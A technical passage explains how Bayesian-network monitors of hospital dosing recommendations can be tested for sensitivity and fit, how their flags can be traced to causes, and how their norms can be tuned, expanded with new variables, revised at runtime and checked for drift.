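The bnmonitor package for the programming language R can do these calculations. *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* (Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson, 2021) demonstrates it on a network learned from 392 women's health records, with nine variables including blood glucose, blood pressure and a later diabetes test. One function plots a chosen probability against a table entry. Another takes a probability that looks wrong and lists single changes that would correct it.

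In the demonstration, the network gave a probability of 0.38 for diabetes in women with high blood pressure, and the user wanted at least 0.40. The software found five possible changes. One lowered the share of women with low glucose from 0.49 to 0.44. Another more than doubled the probability of diabetes in women with low glucose and low body mass, from 0.06 to 0.13. To compare such changes, the package computes how far each would move the whole joint distribution, using a distance introduced by Chan and Darwiche:

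distance = log(largest ratio) − log(smallest ratio)

The ratios compare the old and new probabilities of each full combination of values. When only one yes-or-no entry changes, the distance equals the change in its log odds. The distances for the five changes ranged from 0.19 to 1.67.

The package also tests how well a network fits a set of records. It processes the records one at a time, forecasts each value from the earlier records, and compares the accumulated surprise with the amount expected under the network. A standardised score above 1.96 or below −1.96 suggests a poor fit. Users can also limit the test to one combination of values for a variable's parents. In the demonstration, this located a problem with diabetes forecasts for women with low glucose but a high body mass index.

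For a norm, these tests of fit suit only the factual tables, because records of doses show what doctors do rather than what they should do. The sensitivity functions suit all the tables, because they work the same way whether the numbers came from records or experts. CRAN's *An Implementation of Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, the package's page in the main R archive, also lists functions that measure the strength of each arrow. These could have drawn attention to the gun evidence in the robbery network, where the tables almost cancelled the effect of the arrows.

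### Tracing a flag to the observations behind it

Staff who receive a flag will want to know what caused it. *Anomaly Detection and Attribution Using Bayesian Networks* (Kirk, Legg and El-Mahassni, 2014), a report from Australia's defence research organisation, covers this task, called attribution, together with detection. A Bayesian network splits a joint probability into factors, and *Locating Anomalies Using Bayesian Factorizations and Masks* (Yao, Lendasse and Corona, 2011) uses this factorisation to locate the suspicious values within an anomalous record.

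But a small factor may only mean that the patient is unusual, so a normative monitor should start from the assessment of the output and look for the observations that lowered it.

One way is to remove or change each observation in turn and recalculate. The next table shows the results for a mildly ill patient with impaired kidneys who gets the standard dose, using the acceptability node and a threshold of 0.9.

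| Change to the case | Acceptability of the standard dose |
|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
| remove severity | 0.27 |
| change severity to severe | 0.60 |
| remove the kidney result | 0.896 |
| change the kidney result to normal | 0.99 |

The flag would clear only if the kidney result were normal, so the monitor can report that result as the reason. Removing the result has nearly as large an effect but leaves the dose just under the threshold and still flagged, so the explanation depends slightly on which method the designer picks.

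Changing one observation at a time fails to find a cause when a flag has two sufficient reasons. In the earlier noisy-OR example, impaired kidneys and an interacting drug together gave the dose an acceptability of 0.18. Without the kidney problem it would be 0.45, and without the drug 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, neither change alone clears the flag. The monitor has to try pairs as well, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

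Even a correct attribution to a variable such as "kidney function" doesn't identify the rule that the dose broke, because a protocol may contain several rules about kidneys. To identify the rule, the monitor needs the source that the interviewer recorded for each number. But a row filled in by a formula has no source of its own, and one number may reflect two rules. Separate nodes such as "breaks the kidney rule" solve the problem for strict rules, but nobody appears to have demonstrated a monitor that can identify which expectation led to a flag when expectations allow exceptions.

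### Four causes of a flag

A flag may be right, or it may come from a fault in the monitor. The remedies differ, so the hospital needs to find the cause before it changes anything.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| bad output | the inputs are correct and blind reviewers reject the dose | correct the dose and report the fault |
| wrong norm | reviewers accept the dose for all such patients | revise the table or graph |
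| missing context variable | reviewers accept it for some such patients and can name the difference | add the variable |
| misread input | the monitor's value differs from the original record | repair the data link |

A misread input is the easiest to check, because a nurse can compare the monitor's values with the patient's chart. The monitor can help by calculating the conflict among the inputs alone, which IOconfl excludes by design. A high value is a good reason to suspect a typing error like the one Jensen's team found. Errors also arise when software sorts measurements into categories. Legg's *Variable Discretisation for Anomaly Detection using Bayesian Networks* describes an algorithm that adds categories so that a network can represent very improbable values, which an existing tool had handled badly.

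Misread inputs can also hide bad outputs. If the laboratory link reports impaired kidneys as normal, the monitor passes the standard dose, and investigating flagged cases won't uncover the fault. This is another reason to sample passed cases.

A single case seldom shows whether the norm is wrong or the network is missing a variable. Suppose reviewers look at ten flagged standard doses for severely ill patients with impaired kidneys. If they accept all ten, the table entry is probably too low. If they accept six and say that the other four patients are frail, the network needs a variable for frailty. If they accept six but can't explain the difference, or each reviewer accepts a different six, the reviewers may be applying different norms, and more data will not resolve the disagreement.

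### Changing table entries

Bolt and Renooij (2017) observe in *Structure-based categorisation of Bayesian network parameters* that networks typically need thousands of entries, many of which are bound to be inaccurate. Adjusting entries until the network gives a desired result is called tuning.

Suppose the specialists decide that a standard dose for a mildly ill patient without a kidney result should pass. Its acceptability is 0.896, and any of three small changes would raise it to 0.90. The last column gives Chan and Darwiche's distance.

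| Entry | Old value | New value | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| share of patients with impaired kidneys | 0.10 | 0.0957 | 0.05 |
| acceptability with normal kidneys | 0.99 | 0.9945 | 0.60 |
| acceptability with impaired kidneys | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.63 |

The smallest change is the least defensible, because it alters a fact to get the desired verdict. If careful records show that the share is 10%, the hospital should leave it there. Impairment may be rarer among untested patients, since doctors mostly test patients whose kidneys they already suspect. But in that case the network needs a variable for whether the doctor ordered a test, and lowering the share instead would only hide that the variable is missing.

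A small change in the probabilities can also change many verdicts. In the silent run with half the kidney results missing, any of these three adjustments would cut the flags from 35 per hundred to 5. About 27 of the 30 lost flags would be false alarms, and about three would be correct warnings. The distance measures how much the probabilities move, not how many patients get a different verdict, so the team should rerun the monitor on ordinary cases after every adjustment. It should also test the final version on cases it did not use for tuning.

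Sometimes changing a single entry cannot produce the desired result, and the modeller has to change several together. *Bayesian Networks* (2016) compares two ways of tying entries to each other. One has the greatest effect for small adjustments but can severely limit how far the probability can move. The other lets every entry vary between 0 and 1 and usually lets the probability move further. In *Finding an ϵ-Close Minimal Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, Salmani and Katoen (2023) searched for a nearly minimal set of changes that satisfies a stated constraint, and found this feasible for large networks with up to eight adjustable entries. Renooij, at Utrecht, has recently written with Bolt and Hommersom about how to take uncertainty into account when tuning and about the care that tuning requires.

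These methods find a small change, but its size is not evidence that it is correct. When revising a norm, the team might do better to mark which entries can be changed, and by whom, before running any of these methods.

### Adding a variable without disturbing the rest

When reviewers name a missing fact such as frailty, the hospital has to add a variable for it to the network. Kwisthout (2022), in *Expanding Bayesian networks*, noted that there was no systematic way to do this and proposed the idea of inverse marginalisation. Marginalisation removes a variable by summing over its values, and its inverse adds one.

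Kwisthout and Renooij (2025), in *Inverse Marginalisation for Safely Expanding Bayesian Networks*, call an expansion safe if it leaves the distribution over the original variables unchanged. Their algorithm flags updates that might not be safe. They had clinical systems in mind, whose owners hesitate to update a validated model because it may need to be certified again. After a safe expansion, the owners can reuse much of the earlier analysis. Constantinou, Fenton and Neil (2016), in *Integrating Expert Knowledge with Data in Bayesian Networks*, had a similar aim for networks learned from data. They wanted to add expert variables without changing the network's expectations while those variables are unobserved.

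The arithmetic for a norm is simple. The standard dose has an acceptability of 0.60 in severe illness with impaired kidneys. Suppose a quarter of these patients are frail, and specialists give the dose an acceptability of 0.15 for them. To preserve the old figure, the value x for the other patients must satisfy

0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × x = 0.60

so x is 0.75. The monitor then gives the same verdicts as before whenever frailty is unknown, and it distinguishes the two groups when frailty is known. Every row of the table for Acceptable needs a calculation like this, with the share of frail patients that applies to that row.

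If the specialists instead say 0.90 for the patients who are not frail, the average becomes 0.71. The expansion is no longer safe in Kwisthout and Renooij's sense, but it may be an improvement. The original 0.60 may have been too low because the specialists were thinking of frail patients. A safe expansion preserves the old norm, including its errors, so the hospital should choose one only if reviewers were content with the old verdicts.

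When someone adds a variable to a network learned from data, standard algorithms start from scratch. Kalantari, Greiner and Ramazi (2025) propose a way to avoid this in *Extendable and Iterative Structure Learning Strategy for Bayesian Networks*. Specialists who draw a graph by hand can keep the old arrows, but they should reconsider each missing one.

### Revising norms while a system runs

The revisions so far correct a norm that fails to express what people want. But a norm that expresses this perfectly can still fail to achieve its purpose. Dell'Anna and colleagues therefore use a network to estimate whether norms achieve their purpose, while the norms themselves are explicit obligations outside the network.

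The example is a city where one in ten cars is self-driving. The council wants short journeys and few accidents. It can require self-driving cars to follow one of two navigation services, and junctions to have adaptive traffic lights, static lights or priority signs. This gives 12 possible sets of norms, including one with no norms. The network has nodes for the time of day and the weather, a node for each norm (obeyed, violated or disabled) and a node for each objective (achieved or not). Software learns the probabilities from what happens on the road.

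Once the probabilities have settled, the software checks whether the chance of achieving the objectives is high enough, for example 0.95. If it isn't, the software finds the context where failure is most likely and checks the norms in force there. It disables or relaxes a norm if the objectives are more likely to be achieved without it. It also relaxes a norm if the objectives are more likely to be achieved when cars violate it than when they obey it. If obedience helps but cars often violate the norm when the objectives aren't achieved, the software makes the norm stricter or replaces it. In a traffic simulation, this procedure found the best norms with fewer revisions than the same search without the network.

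A hospital could ask a similar question about its kidney rule by comparing kidney damage in patients whose doctors followed the monitor's flags and patients whose doctors overrode them. But doctors probably override flags mainly for stronger patients, so the rule could look useless even if it protects the others. The traffic software can switch a norm on and off and measure the result, which a hospital can rarely do. Software also should not relax a legal requirement because breaking it gives better results. The hospital should give the estimate to its drug safety committee as evidence, and the committee should make any change to the rule.

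### When practice drifts

A norm that passed every test can become outdated. The mix of patients may change, the developers may update the automated system, or the hospital may adopt a new protocol. Any of these changes may raise or lower the number of flags, but the count alone is not enough to identify the cause.

A change in the share of recommendations the monitor flags may be due to chance. Suppose the monitor normally flags 6% of recommendations, and in one month it flags 45 of 500 instead of the expected 30. That is 2.8 standard deviations above the average, so it deserves attention. But a hospital that investigates every month outside the usual limit of 1.96 standard deviations will have at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years.

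In *Expert Monitoring*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024) propose asking experts in advance which events could cause trouble. In their example, an online shop uses a model to predict which customers will leave. If the shop advertises to young people, its customers become younger, but the predictions remain valid. If a competitor advertises to young people, the shop's young customers visit its pages less often and the predictions become wrong. Both events change the model's inputs, and ordinary drift detection cannot distinguish the harmful change from the harmless one. The engineers on call often cannot do so either, because another team built the model.

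In the proposal, experts describe each event as a small Bayesian model of how the inputs would change. For instance, they might expect the average customer age to fall to 18, give or take a year. They also estimate how likely the event is and suggest a response. When the inputs shift, software calculates how much better each event explains the recent data than the monitored model's training data do, and shows the results to the engineer. In simulations, the software identified events most reliably when the experts' estimates were accurate and confident. Inaccurate estimates could still work if the experts had said they were unsure. Leest and colleagues had not yet tried the method with real experts.

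A hospital pharmacist could supply such events for a dose monitor. A drug shortage would make reduced doses more common for all patients. Admitting more kidney patients to the ward would also make reduced doses more common, but only because more patients had impaired kidneys. If both patterns were encoded in the monitor, it could suggest the more likely explanation, and staff could suspend the affected part of the norm during a shortage instead of dismissing each flag by hand.

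If a hospital changes its protocol but the doctors and the automated system carry on as before, no statistical test can detect the change, because the data look the same. The monitor then keeps passing doses that the hospital no longer accepts. To prevent this, the hospital can record a source, an owner and a review date for each part of the norm, and require whoever changes the protocol to notify the owners of the affected parts.
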